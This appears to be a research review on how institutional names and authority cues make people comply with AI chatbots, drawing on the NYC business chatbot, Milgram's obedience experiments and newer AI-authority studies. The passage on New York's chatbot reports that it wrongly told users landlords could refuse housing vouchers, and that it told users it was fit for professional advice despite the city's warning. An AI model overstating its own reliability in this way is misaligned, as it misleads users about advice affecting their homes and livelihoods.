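# How institutional branding and claimed authority make people comply with AI systems

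## How an institution's name can give a chatbot authority

Governments, universities, employers and companies now offer chatbots under their own names. In the United States, chatbots run by the tax, social security and disease control agencies have handled more than 70 million interactions, according to *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about public services. Often a technology company built the underlying language model. The organisation that offers it to users, called the deployer, adds a logo, a web address and perhaps documents for it to draw on. People who see the logo or address may believe that the system has a right to advise or direct them. That belief is the system's apparent authority, and it can exist whether or not anyone has given the system that right.

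In October 2023, New York City announced a chatbot for business owners, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, and promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Reporters later asked it whether landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a form of government rent support, and it answered that they could. Landlords in New York can't do this, except in rare circumstances, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

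If a chatbot with no official name showed the same sentence to a voucher holder whom a landlord had just refused, she might well believe it. But she could also consider that the chatbot is a general-purpose product and that the city may see the matter differently. That doubt is much harder to have on the city's own site, because the city appears to have answered already.

Chatbots without an institution's name also make mistakes of this kind. Ross (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for the Tenants' Union of New South Wales, asking about a landlord who had given 41 days' notice by text message (*AI & tenancy advice*). All three got the law broadly right, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave the impression that the notice period was always 90 days. It is 60 days for some renters, so a renter who believed the chatbots might fight a valid notice. The consumer group Which?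 also found risky errors when it put 40 everyday questions to six AI tools (*ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*). It is uncertain whether an official name makes people more likely to act on a wrong answer. The New York reporting can't settle this because it documents the chatbot's answers but not what landlords or tenants did after reading them.

### Trust, reliance, compliance and obedience

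Trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, defines it as the expectation that a system will help its user when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output to make a decision, and overreliance is doing so when the output is wrong. Compliance is doing what a message asks, for whatever reason. Obedience is when people comply with an order because of who gives it, even when it goes against their own judgment.

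The voucher holder could show any of these without the others. She may think well of the city's chatbot and never use it. She may rely on its answer to decide which flats to view, even though nobody has asked her to do anything. She complies if the chatbot's reply includes a request to fill in a form and she does so because the form looks useful. She obeys only if she gives up a flat because the city told her to, even though she believes the law entitles her to it.

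Surveys of branded chatbots mostly measure trust, but people often read the results as if they measured compliance. The two are only loosely connected. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies of automation and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so those who trusted a system more did not necessarily depend on it more. A fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), found a closer link, with a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and agreement with its advice. That still leaves about four-fifths of the variation in agreement unexplained. The paper also reports negative correlations within the separate experimental groups, which are hard to reconcile with the pooled figure.

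There can be a wide gap between how willing people say they are to follow a chatbot's advice and what they actually do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, the students learned which answer was correct. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth, those students still adopted its answer 61% of the time, against a chance baseline of about 40%. In a survey afterward, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. The group had only 37 students, and they were easy to persuade in the fifth conversation because it covered a question each of them felt unsure about.

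How much people trust an adviser doesn't always determine how much they rely on it. Someone with a deadline and nobody else to ask will use an adviser she doubts. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students criticised AI answers for invented facts and shallow reasoning but still relied on them heavily, partly because asking a human expert was socially harder. Conversely, a tenant who thinks highly of the city may still check its chatbot's answer with a lawyer because her home is at stake. A small increase in trust also won't change the behaviour of someone who was already going to follow the answer. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) found higher trust in a university's own chatbot than in ChatGPT, but no significant difference in how carefully people reported checking the answers.

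### Five routes from a name to an action

If an institution's name does change what people do, it could be because they believe the institution's chatbot has its expertise. A city writes, or at least enforces, its housing rules, so a reader assumes that its chatbot knows them. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) describes two related biases: authority bias, in which users assume that a system is correct because it appears knowledgeable, and the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as a polished interface, leads them to assume others. If the name works this way, it should have less effect on readers who know the subject and little effect outside the institution's field. A health ministry's name, for example, should add little to advice about car insurance.

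An institution's name can also imply a right to command, the kind of authority that Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments made famous. People may follow an instruction they think is mistaken because they accept that the institution is entitled to give it. Researchers call that acceptance legitimacy. It is limited to certain matters, so an employer can tell staff which form to use but has no standing to tell them how to vote. Much of what official chatbots produce is advice rather than orders, such as a city website's answers to questions, so obedience in the strict sense may explain less of people's compliance than the word "authority" suggests.

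People may also follow a system that carries an institution's name because they expect the institution to answer for its advice. A shopkeeper might reason that the city could hardly fine her for doing what its own chatbot advised. That reasoning is understandable, though it may be wrong in law. Kevin D. Kim, one of the New York officials behind the chatbot, saw the risk to the government. Speaking about an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer on refunds had led to a lawsuit, he said, "That can't happen to government", The Markup reported. If people comply because they expect accountability, a clear disclaimer that answers may be wrong or are not binding should reduce compliance by removing that assurance.

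People who fear a penalty can comply without trusting the institution. A tax office can fine people and an employer can fire them, so a reader may obey a message sent in the name of either, even if they think the sender is incompetent. This kind of compliance should increase with the size of the threatened penalty and with the reader's belief that the sender can impose it.

Lastly, Hannig and colleagues suggest that a known institution's branding makes a new system feel familiar, and that people tend to trust what is familiar. If so, a supermarket's name might increase trust as much as a ministry's, and the effect would have little to do with authority.

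A single city logo can trigger all five at once. An experiment that shows the logo to only half the participants can show that the name matters. Finding out why requires further variations, such as a famous name with no expertise or an expert body with no power to punish.

### Trust transfer and visible cues

Some of these routes depend on trust transfer, in which a user's trust in an institution carries over to a system that bears its name. The user has no history with the chatbot, so she judges it by her experience with the city, bank or university behind it.

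Hannig and colleagues use the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, a theory from psychology, to explain how this might happen. Users can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness, so they form an impression from the cues they can observe. The impression is accurate to the extent that relevant cues are available and users notice and interpret them correctly. A published error rate would be a relevant cue. A logo, seal, web domain or job title is an authority cue, which suggests a right to advise or direct but may have no connection with how the AI model works. New York's chatbot, for example, carried the city's branding but ran on Microsoft's AI service.

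People may also transfer the wrong kind of trust from an institution to its chatbot. A resident can have good reason to believe that the city doesn't want to mislead her, but that doesn't mean a language model under the city's logo will get the voucher rule right. The institution's good will isn't guaranteed either. Gulati and Oliver argue that users should think of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose aims the deploying organisation sets. That seems too harsh for a housing helpline, but it is a fair warning about a bank's or an airline's chatbot.

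### What stands behind the name

Sometimes an institution really does back the content that carries its name, in that it has checked the content, corrects it, and will answer for it. New York City's *Unlawful Evictions Tenant Rights Flyer* is a simple example. It is a fixed text that states that lockouts are illegal and gives a phone number for tenants who can't tell whether a paper is a genuine eviction order. A chatbot could have this kind of backing, but the deployer has to provide it in addition to the logo.

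Careless over-branding happens when an institution puts its own name on a system and the name leads users to expect more than the institution is ready to stand behind. New York City's chatbot is an example. After the first press reports, the city changed the page to describe a "beta product" and warned users not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the reply was yes, which contradicted the warning on the same city-branded site. The chatbot stayed up for almost two more years. A new mayor then called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026 (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

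In impersonation, a fraudster copies the logo, the tone or the voice of an official, and the institution has no part in the system. To the person reading the screen, this can look exactly like the other two cases, so the psychology may be much the same, but the remedies differ. A deployer can fix over-branding by improving the system or toning down the presentation. To deal with an impostor, it needs ways for people to check who is speaking, and help from the police and the courts.

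### When more compliance helps

Suppose that an official name does make people act on a chatbot's answers more often. Whether this is good depends on how often the answers are wrong and what a mistake costs. Let *e* be the share of wrong answers, *b* the benefit of acting on a right one, and *h* the harm of acting on a wrong one. If people act on right and wrong answers at the same rate, an increase in that rate does good on average only if

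(1 − *e*) × *b* > *e* × *h*

or, rearranged, if *h*/*b* is below (1 − *e*)/*e*. Take an error rate of 5%. Out of 100 answers, 95 are right and 5 are wrong, so acting on all of them brings 95*b* and costs 5*h*. The two are equal when *h* is 19 times *b*. Below that ratio more compliance helps, and above it more compliance hurts, even though the chatbot is right 19 times out of 20.

In actual questions, the harm *h* can be more than 19 times the benefit *b*. Suppose a landlord asks whether he may change the locks on a tenant of two months. A right answer saves him a telephone call. If he acts on a wrong answer, he commits a misdemeanor. New York Courts' *Illegal Lock-outs* explains that nobody may evict an occupant of 30 days or more without a court order. The tenant, who never saw the chatbot, loses her home in the meantime, and *h* includes her loss too. The benefit is also often small because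 many people would have found the right answer elsewhere, so the chatbot saves them only time.

Error rates on public-service questions have also been well above 5%. Liu and colleagues put 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia to ten AI models with web search. The best model got 78.3% right. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions. The models did worst on local rules, where their average was 56.7%. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if it picked out every correct option and no others, so these figures overstate how often a user would come away with something harmful. Newer models may do better too. Put into the formula, the results give these break-even points:

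| Who answers | Share wrong (*e*) | Break-even *h*/*b* |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 5% | 19 |
| Five people with a search engine | 7.3% | 12.6 |
| Best of the ten models | 21.7% | 3.6 |
| Average of the ten models, local rules only | 43.3% | 1.3 |

The formula assumes that people can't tell good answers from bad, and its results change if they can, even partly. With an error rate of 5%, *b* at 1 and *h* at 30, people who act on all of 100 answers end up with a net loss of 55. If they instead act on 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, they end up with a net gain of 46. If an official logo then raises both rates by 15 percentage points, to 95% and 35%, the gain falls to about 38. Whatever the stakes, it helps to make people more willing to act on right answers or less willing to act on wrong ones. Raising both rates by the same amount helps only if the error rate is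 below the break-even point.

The aim should be for people to follow correct advice much more often than incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis call a similar idea "appropriate reliance", meaning that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants adopted an AI adviser's answer 78% of the time when it was true and 63% when it was false, a gap of 15 percentage points. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%, a gap of 32 points, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

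A logo is poorly suited to helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears above both. People need information that varies with the answer, such as an admission of doubt or later news of whether the advice was correct, but both are scarce. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, compared chatbot answers about public services with official sources, in work connected with *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), a set of 22,066 questions on UK government services. The chatbots rarely admitted ignorance and attempted every question, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed a reliable chatbot 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were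 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. A tenant who accepts that her voucher is worthless and looks elsewhere may never get any feedback.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

An ideal test of whether an institution's name widens the gap, narrows it or has no effect would give people the same answers with and without the name, include some deliberately wrong answers, and observe what people do when their decisions have real consequences. Few sources of evidence come close to this.

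Obedience experiments with human authorities measure behaviour under pressure, but the authority is a person in the room. Experiments in which a robot or chatbot gives the orders are closer to the subject of this report, but ethics rules keep the stakes low and participants may guess that nothing bad can happen. Real emergencies have high stakes, but researchers can't repeat one with a different source giving the instructions. Studies that vary the label on a piece of advice best isolate the effect of the name, but many of them only ask people how much they trust the advice rather than measure whether they follow it.

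Records from working chatbots show which errors reached the public. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations, notes that even full transcripts capture what users say next but mostly not their private beliefs or later decisions. Fraud reports do show people acting on a false claim of authority, sometimes at ruinous cost. But they come from victims who chose to report the fraud, so they can't show what share of targets complied or how many would have paid without the official name.

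## Experiments on obedience to human authorities

In August 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, began a series of experiments on how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when another person told them to. He ran one version away from Yale and without its name, an early test of how much an institution's prestige adds to obedience.

### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the obedience experiment. Forty men aged 20 to 50, from New Haven and the surrounding towns, came to Yale for what they thought was a study of memory. Each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened. A biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter, and a trained accomplice posed as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the real participant the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner".

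The learner sat strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher had a machine in front of him with 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The machine was fake, but each teacher first felt a real 45-volt shock from a hidden battery. The teacher then read out pairs of words and tested the learner's memory of them. After every wrong answer, he had to announce the voltage, give the shock and move one switch higher.

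At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing from him. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer and carry on. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four "prods" to use in a fixed order. The first was "Please continue." The next two were that the experiment required the teacher to continue and that continuing was absolutely essential. The last was "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

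In Milgram's experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) went all the way to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. A group of Yale psychology students had predicted that about 1% would reach the maximum. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered, and some condemned what they were doing while they did it, which is why Milgram could speak of obedience and not just compliance. The experimenter had no power to punish them and the money was already theirs, so fear of a penalty can't explain the result. They may have trusted the experimenter's expertise when he assured them that the shocks caused no permanent damage. They may also have believed that he was entitled to give the instructions, or that he would answer for the outcome.

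Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) note in *Meta-Milgram*, a statistical synthesis of Milgram's experiments, that many participants seem to have been sceptical about the set-up, and that Milgram's own notes suggest some versions were hard to take seriously. Milgram had written that no participant suspected the machine. Tape recordings in his archive also show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods. Participants who thought the shocks were fake weren't acting against their conscience when they pressed the last switch, so the 65% may overstate how many people would have harmed someone. Comparisons between versions are less affected if disbelief and improvised pressure were about equally common in each, but nobody measured whether they were.

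### From Yale to Bridgeport

Milgram listed nine features that might explain the high rate of obedience, starting with Yale's "unimpeachable reputation." To test it, he repeated the experiment in a dingy office with no visible tie to the university, in the industrial city of Bridgeport. In the script he used, the learner mentions heart trouble at the start and later protests about it from the next room. At Yale, 26 of 40 participants (65%) had also obeyed with this script. In Bridgeport, 19 of 40 (47.5%) did.

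The gap of 17.5 percentage points looks large, but the groups were small. If the office made no difference, the best estimate of the true rate comes from both groups together: 45 out of 80, or 56.25%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by luck, is then

√(0.5625 × 0.4375 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.111

The observed gap of 17.5 points is about 1.58 standard errors (0.175/0.111). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, about 11% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.11), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from obedience 39 points lower in Bridgeport to 4 points higher, so the data are compatible with a huge effect of Yale's name and with none. If the true gap was 17.5 points, Milgram would have needed about 125 people at each site to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 40 at each site, he had about a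 one in three chance.

Another of Milgram's versions shows that the obedience rate could change substantially for no theoretical reason. He ran the heart-trouble script at Yale a second time with different actors as experimenter and learner, and 20 out of 40 participants obeyed. The rate was 15 points lower with the new actors, nearly as large a drop as the one on leaving Yale. When both Yale groups are counted together, the gap between Yale and Bridgeport shrinks to 10 points (*p* ≈ 0.30).

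The Bridgeport experiment didn't settle the matter, though psychologists still cite it as if it had. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, wrote that compliance should fall in commercial premises and that "It does." Compliance fell in the sample, but 80 people are too few to show that it would fall again. Even if the figures are taken at face value, most of the obedience remained without the university. Bridgeport also removed only Yale and kept the experimenter, the machine, the prods and the scientific purpose, so it tested the effect of replacing a famous name with an obscure one rather than the effect of having no institution.

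### What mattered across 21 versions

Milgram ran 23 versions in all. For *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry set aside two in which obeying meant stopping the shocks and combined the other 21. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts, so the famous 65% is well above the overall rate. These are some of the versions that bear on apparent authority:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
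|---|---|
| Heart-trouble script at Yale | 26 of 40 |
| Same script, different actors | 20 of 40 |
| Same script, Bridgeport office | 19 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, with a phone number to reach him | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and puts a fellow participant in charge of shock levels | 11 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves, and a fellow participant only suggests shock levels | 4 of 20 |
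| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |

The synthesis coded each version on 14 features and estimated how each one changed the odds of obedience (the number who obey for each one who refuses) with the others held constant. Direct instruction mattered most. In the three versions where nobody told the teacher to raise the voltage, 12% of teachers went to the highest voltage, compared with 49% in the other versions. After adjustment for the other features, the odds without direct instruction were about a sixteenth of the odds with it. Obedience was also lower when the experimenters contradicted each other, when fellow teachers refused to go on and when the experimenter was out of the room.

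If that carries over to chatbots, the wording of a message may matter more than the logo above it. A city chatbot that explains the rules and leaves the decision to the reader is closer to the version of the experiment in which 1 of 40 people obeyed than to the version in which 26 of 40 did.

In two versions, an accomplice posing as a participant took over the experimenter's role. Obedience was 38% in these versions and 44% in the others, which is not a significant difference. With the other features held constant, obedience was unexpectedly higher under this illegitimate authority (*p* = 0.004), but Haslam, Loughnan and Perry warn that this result may be unreliable because the features overlap. Few people obeyed when the accomplice only suggested shock levels, and in the calculation the lack of direct instruction accounts for this. When the experimenter had assigned him to choose the levels,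 11 out of 20 obeyed.

It is doubtful that the second man was illegitimate, because although he had no expertise, someone who did had given him a mandate. A chatbot with a city's name on it is in a similar position, so the 11 out of 20 might mean that delegated authority works about as well as the original, though 20 people are too few to be sure.

The synthesis found no significant effect of the move to Bridgeport. This adds less to the earlier calculation than the total of 740 people might suggest, because only one of the 21 versions took place outside Yale. The adjusted odds of obedience in Bridgeport were about two-thirds of those at Yale, with a 95% interval from roughly one-third to one and a half times the Yale odds. The other estimates also deserve some caution. They treat the 740 people as independent observations, even though the features varied only between versions and several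 appeared in just one. Two versions with identical codes differed by 15 points, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the published *p*-values imply.

Participants obeyed less when the experimenter was absent, which matters for systems that give instructions through a screen. Across the four versions in which he left, 33% obeyed, compared with 46% when he stayed. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that researchers at SWPS University in Poland, who revisited the causes of obedience in Milgram's study, also found that the experimenter's physical closeness increased obedience. Yet 15 of the 40 teachers who had only recorded instructions still continued to the final shock. They had met the experimenter first and knew how to reach him by telephone. Chatbot users normally have not met anyone in that role and have no one to telephone. Later researchers put a robot in the experimenter's place,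 which restored a physical presence in the room.

### A newer test of prestige

Ethics committees no longer allow anyone to run Milgram's full procedure. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger introduced a shorter version, "obedience lite", which stops at 150 volts. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues used it in *Doubting the power of prestige* (2025) to test whether prestige affects obedience. They recruited participants online and replaced the large shock machine with a small device connected to a computer. They varied whether the experiment took place at a university and whether its stated purpose was scientific research or marketing. Obedience was close to Milgram's levels, and neither the place nor the purpose made a significant difference.

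This bears more closely on branding than Bridgeport does, because the marketing version removed the scientific cause as well as the university. It does not prove that a name has no effect, because the shortened procedure produces very high obedience, which leaves little room for prestige to raise it. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people in the standard condition pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of 40 who had first taught the learner the material. Even that drop, from 90% to 77.5%, was not statistically significant. The result on prestige is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. *Authority Knows No Gender*, another recent study in the Milgram tradition, found equivalent obedience to male and female experimenters.

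Of the two direct tests of institutional prestige, one showed a non-significant drop in obedience and the other showed no effect. Neither supports the confident claim, common in accounts of Milgram, that people obeyed because the experiment was run at Yale.

### Uniforms and telephoned orders

Outside the laboratory, some authority cues have had much larger effects. In *The Social Power of a Uniform* (Bickman, 1974), a man dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped people in the street and asked them to move away from a bus stop, pick up a paper bag or give a stranger a dime. People complied more often with the guard than with the other two. Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge*, a popular summary, reports that 33% complied with the dime request from the civilian and 89% from the guard, though it wrongly calls the guard a police officer. It gives a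 total of 153 pedestrians, or about 17 for each combination of outfit and request if they were evenly divided. The rates are therefore rough, but chance would rarely produce a gap that wide.

People deferred to the guard even when he told them to give away money, which he had no authority to demand. To find out why, Bickman ran a second experiment in which he varied whether the guard could watch the person after making the request. This made no difference to compliance, which counts against fear of being caught as the explanation. By elimination, Bickman concluded that the guard's power most likely came from legitimacy. But in two questionnaires, college students did not rate the guard as more powerful or more legitimate than the milkman or the civilian.

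The students may have differed from people in the street, or people may respond to a uniform without being able to report it. In the second case, a survey that asks users whether a logo gives a chatbot more right to tell them what to do could miss a real effect.

A 1966 hospital study came closer to an institution's working chain of command. Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses on duty and order twice the maximum labelled dose of an unfamiliar drug, claiming it was urgent. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them. The team also compared this behaviour with written answers about the same situation, in which almost every nurse said she would refuse, according to JoVE, a publisher of science videos.

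Milgram's participants obeyed less when the experimenter was at a distance, but the nurses obeyed a caller they couldn't see, probably because taking orders from doctors was part of their job. About half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose and assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. The others never noticed it. The result is therefore not simply one of obedience, since the nurses trusted the doctor's expertise or failed to check the dose, rather than giving up a firm judgment of their own because an authority told them to.

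Eleven years later, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment with Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor in the hospital, and the nurses could talk to colleagues before acting. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards. Simply Psychology reports that Rank and Jacobson thought nurses could justify a refusal more easily if they knew what an overdose would do.

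Several things differed between the two studies, so they can't show whether knowledge, consultation or the passing of a decade contributed most to the drop in compliance. They do show that compliance fell sharply even though the doctor's name was more familiar. A landlord's lawyer who asks a city chatbot about housing vouchers is in the position of the nurses told to give Valium, while a first-time tenant, alone and asking about a rule she has never heard of, is closer to Hofling's nurses. People who impersonate police officers over the phone also work under conditions like Hofling's.

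### Why people obeyed

Milgram's own explanation was the agentic state, in which people see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes instead of acting autonomously. He thought people in this state no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. They may feel terrible about the learner, but the decision seems to belong to the experimenter.

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a different account, which they call engaged followership. (This Haslam is not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.) They argue that participants continue because they identify with the scientific project and with the experimenter as its representative, and stop when they identify more with the learner. Haslam and Reicher also treat the conflict as real, describing participants who sweat and try to argue their way out because they face two moral demands that they can't both meet.

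Much of the dispute is about the fourth and last prod. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) points out that only this prod is plainly an order, and that participants refused nearly every time the experimenter used it. This counts against the view that people were blindly following orders. The order-like prod also worked worst in an experiment that gave different participants different prods, which suggests that it didn't fail only because participants had already resisted three others.

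Grzyb and Dolinski defend the agentic state. They argue that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, so the success of the milder prods proves little against the theory. They think the fourth prod failed because it broke a promise that participants could withdraw at any time. But Milgram's 1963 paper records only a weaker assurance, that the men could keep their money whatever happened. The defence fits modern replications, which repeat the right to withdraw several times, better than it fits the original.

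The weakness of the fourth prod is compatible with the finding that direct instruction mattered most, because the prods came after the teacher had been told to raise the voltage and had hesitated. In the versions without direct instruction, nobody told him to raise it. People seem to need someone to tell them what to do, and to resent hearing that they have no choice. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) describes an experiment consistent with the first point. The researchers told people to shred bugs in a coffee grinder that had been secretly altered, and reminded one group that they were free to choose. Without the reminder, a sense of duty to the experimenter dominated and people reluctantly went ahead, according to the University of Regensburg (2023).

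Evidence is mixed on whether obedient people hand responsibility over to the authority. After his experiments, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the learner, the experimenter and themselves. If obedient participants had handed over responsibility, they should have assigned most of it to the experimenter, but they assigned him only slightly more than themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people may have judged themselves differently afterwards than when they pressed the switch. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

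The evidence for engaged followership is also limited. *Shock Treatment* restaged five versions of Milgram's experiment with professional actors, who stayed in character without knowing what the experiment was about. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave higher shocks. But the study had only 14 actors, and they did not report whom they had identified with until after they had acted. In interviews with 46 of Milgram's real participants, only 11 said unprompted that they had continued because the experiment was important.

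The best experimental support comes from *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022), which tested something unusually close to branding. In the first study, 198 postgraduates saw 30 photographs of groups on a screen and had to pick an insulting word for each. The series began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park, so the task grew steadily more unpleasant. Every page had a button to continue and a smaller one to stop. Half the participants saw a banner that read "Cognitive Neuroscience Research Group" and showed a brain. The others saw one that read "Social Science Research Group" and showed two people talking. As the researchers expected, participants saw neuroscience as the more genuine science.

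The neuroscience group completed 22.8 pages on average, and the social science group completed 18.1. A second study, with 396 people, found an effect in the same direction, but a third, with 382, found none. Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by late 2020, when they ran the third study, but this is a guess made after the fact. In the first study, people from one recruitment site also completed 4.3 more pages than people from another, a difference almost as large as the one between the banners. The measured rise in trust was small and did not significantly explain why people continued.

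Grzyb and Dolinski object to an earlier study with the same kind of task because nobody suffered harm and no authority put real pressure on anyone. This is a fair criticism of a theory about Milgram's laboratory, but it matters much less for chatbots, where the question is how a user responds when alone with a web page and an organisation's banner. Birney and colleagues found a moderate effect in that situation, but it didn't always appear.

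Grzyb and Dolinski's other objections are harder to dismiss. If shared commitment to science drove obedience, a marketing test should have produced less of it, but in the 2025 experiment on prestige it didn't. They also cite one of Reicher and Haslam's own studies, in which psychologists read descriptions of Milgram's versions and judged how far each would make people identify with the experimenter or the learner. The psychologists judged that the heart-trouble version would make people identify more strongly with the learner, yet it had one of the highest rates of obedience.

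*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) introduced a method that avoids Milgram's deceptions by using real shocks and no cover story. Le and Caspar (2026) used this method in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, in which participants received orders to give another person mildly painful shocks. Those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused no less often than those who didn't. Several earlier studies of this type had also found no reliable link between identification and obedience. These results are a setback for engaged followership, but not a decisive one, because the researchers measured identification and split participants at the median rather than varying it experimentally, and the shocks were much milder than the 450 volts Milgram's participants believed they were giving.

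Milgram noticed that people dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they broke off to the experimenter's face, and this simpler explanation may account for a good deal of the obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that divided the versions of his experiment by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. An average of 54.6% of participants went to the end in versions that required a clash, compared with 11.3% in those that didn't.

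### What this predicts for a branded machine

If the agentic state is the right explanation, an official name should make users more likely to comply when they accept that the institution is in charge and can treat the decision as the institution's. A tenant who drops a claim because the city's chatbot told her to would say, and feel, that the city had decided. Even a polite instruction from an accepted authority can work as an order. A notice that the answer is only information and that the choice is hers should weaken the effect by returning responsibility to her.

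Engaged followership predicts that the same logo will affect people differently. A health ministry's name should increase compliance among people who share its aims, have little effect on those who are indifferent, and perhaps reduce compliance among those who distrust it. An experiment that reports only the average could miss strong effects because the increases and decreases cancel out. The theory also predicts that reasons will work better than commands. More people should fill in a form if a message explains that it helps the city protect tenants than if the message says they have no choice.

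Birney and colleagues' results suggest that avoiding a confrontation can't be the whole explanation for why people obeyed Milgram's experimenter. Their participants could leave at any time by clicking a button, and no one was there to be offended if they did, yet 588 out of 976 across the first three studies completed all 30 pages. However, the task was mild and the participants had volunteered for it. If people obeyed Milgram's experimenter mainly to avoid a confrontation, most chatbots should have little power to command, whatever name they carry, because users can close the browser tab without offending anyone. The exceptions would be systems that feel like a person in the room, or settings where a manager or official will see the refusal.

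## Experiments in which a robot or chatbot gives the orders

The main explanations of Milgram's results depend on the authority being a person who can take the blame or be offended by a refusal, and a machine may be unable to do either. Researchers have tested whether this matters by comparing a robot or chatbot with a human in the role of experimenter, manager or rule-maker. In some experiments people complied equally often with both, and in one, compliance was 40 percentage points higher with the human. Hardly any of the experiments varied the name of an institution, so they mostly show how much authority an AI system has without institutional branding.

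### A costly rule from ChatGPT

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. In December 2025, the researchers recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw 20 coins on a screen, worth ten cents apiece. One coin vanished every second, and pressing a "Stop" button saved whatever was left. But the instructions included a rule to press the button only after a sign on the screen had changed from minus to plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20 out of a possible $2.

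Participants gained nothing by following the rule. Nobody punished violations or lost money because of them, and people who stopped early still had to wait out the remaining seconds, so they saved no time. Participants had to answer questions about the payoffs before they could begin, so confusion is an unlikely explanation for compliance. Following the rule cost less than it appears, however, because only one of the study's four paid parts, drawn at random, counted towards each person's bonus. If all four were equally likely to be drawn, the average cost was about 30 cents.

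About half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest read that a US Prolific user had. Both statements had some basis in fact. In an earlier pilot, 28.2% of 291 Prolific users said they would impose the rule, and ChatGPT said so in 45 of 100 separate chats. The researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would follow the human's rule more often, but 64.3% followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the human's.

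The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two rates are the same, as Milgram's small Bridgeport experiment showed. Suri and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which sets a threshold for a difference too small to matter and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Their threshold was 6.7 percentage points. It came from an earlier experiment on how far people change their behaviour to please a researcher, where 6.7 points was the upper end of the plausible range. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between ChatGPT and the human has to lie entirely within 6.7 points of zero. The standard error can be worked out from the two compliance rates:

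√(0.643 × 0.357/487 + 0.639 × 0.361/490) ≈ 0.031

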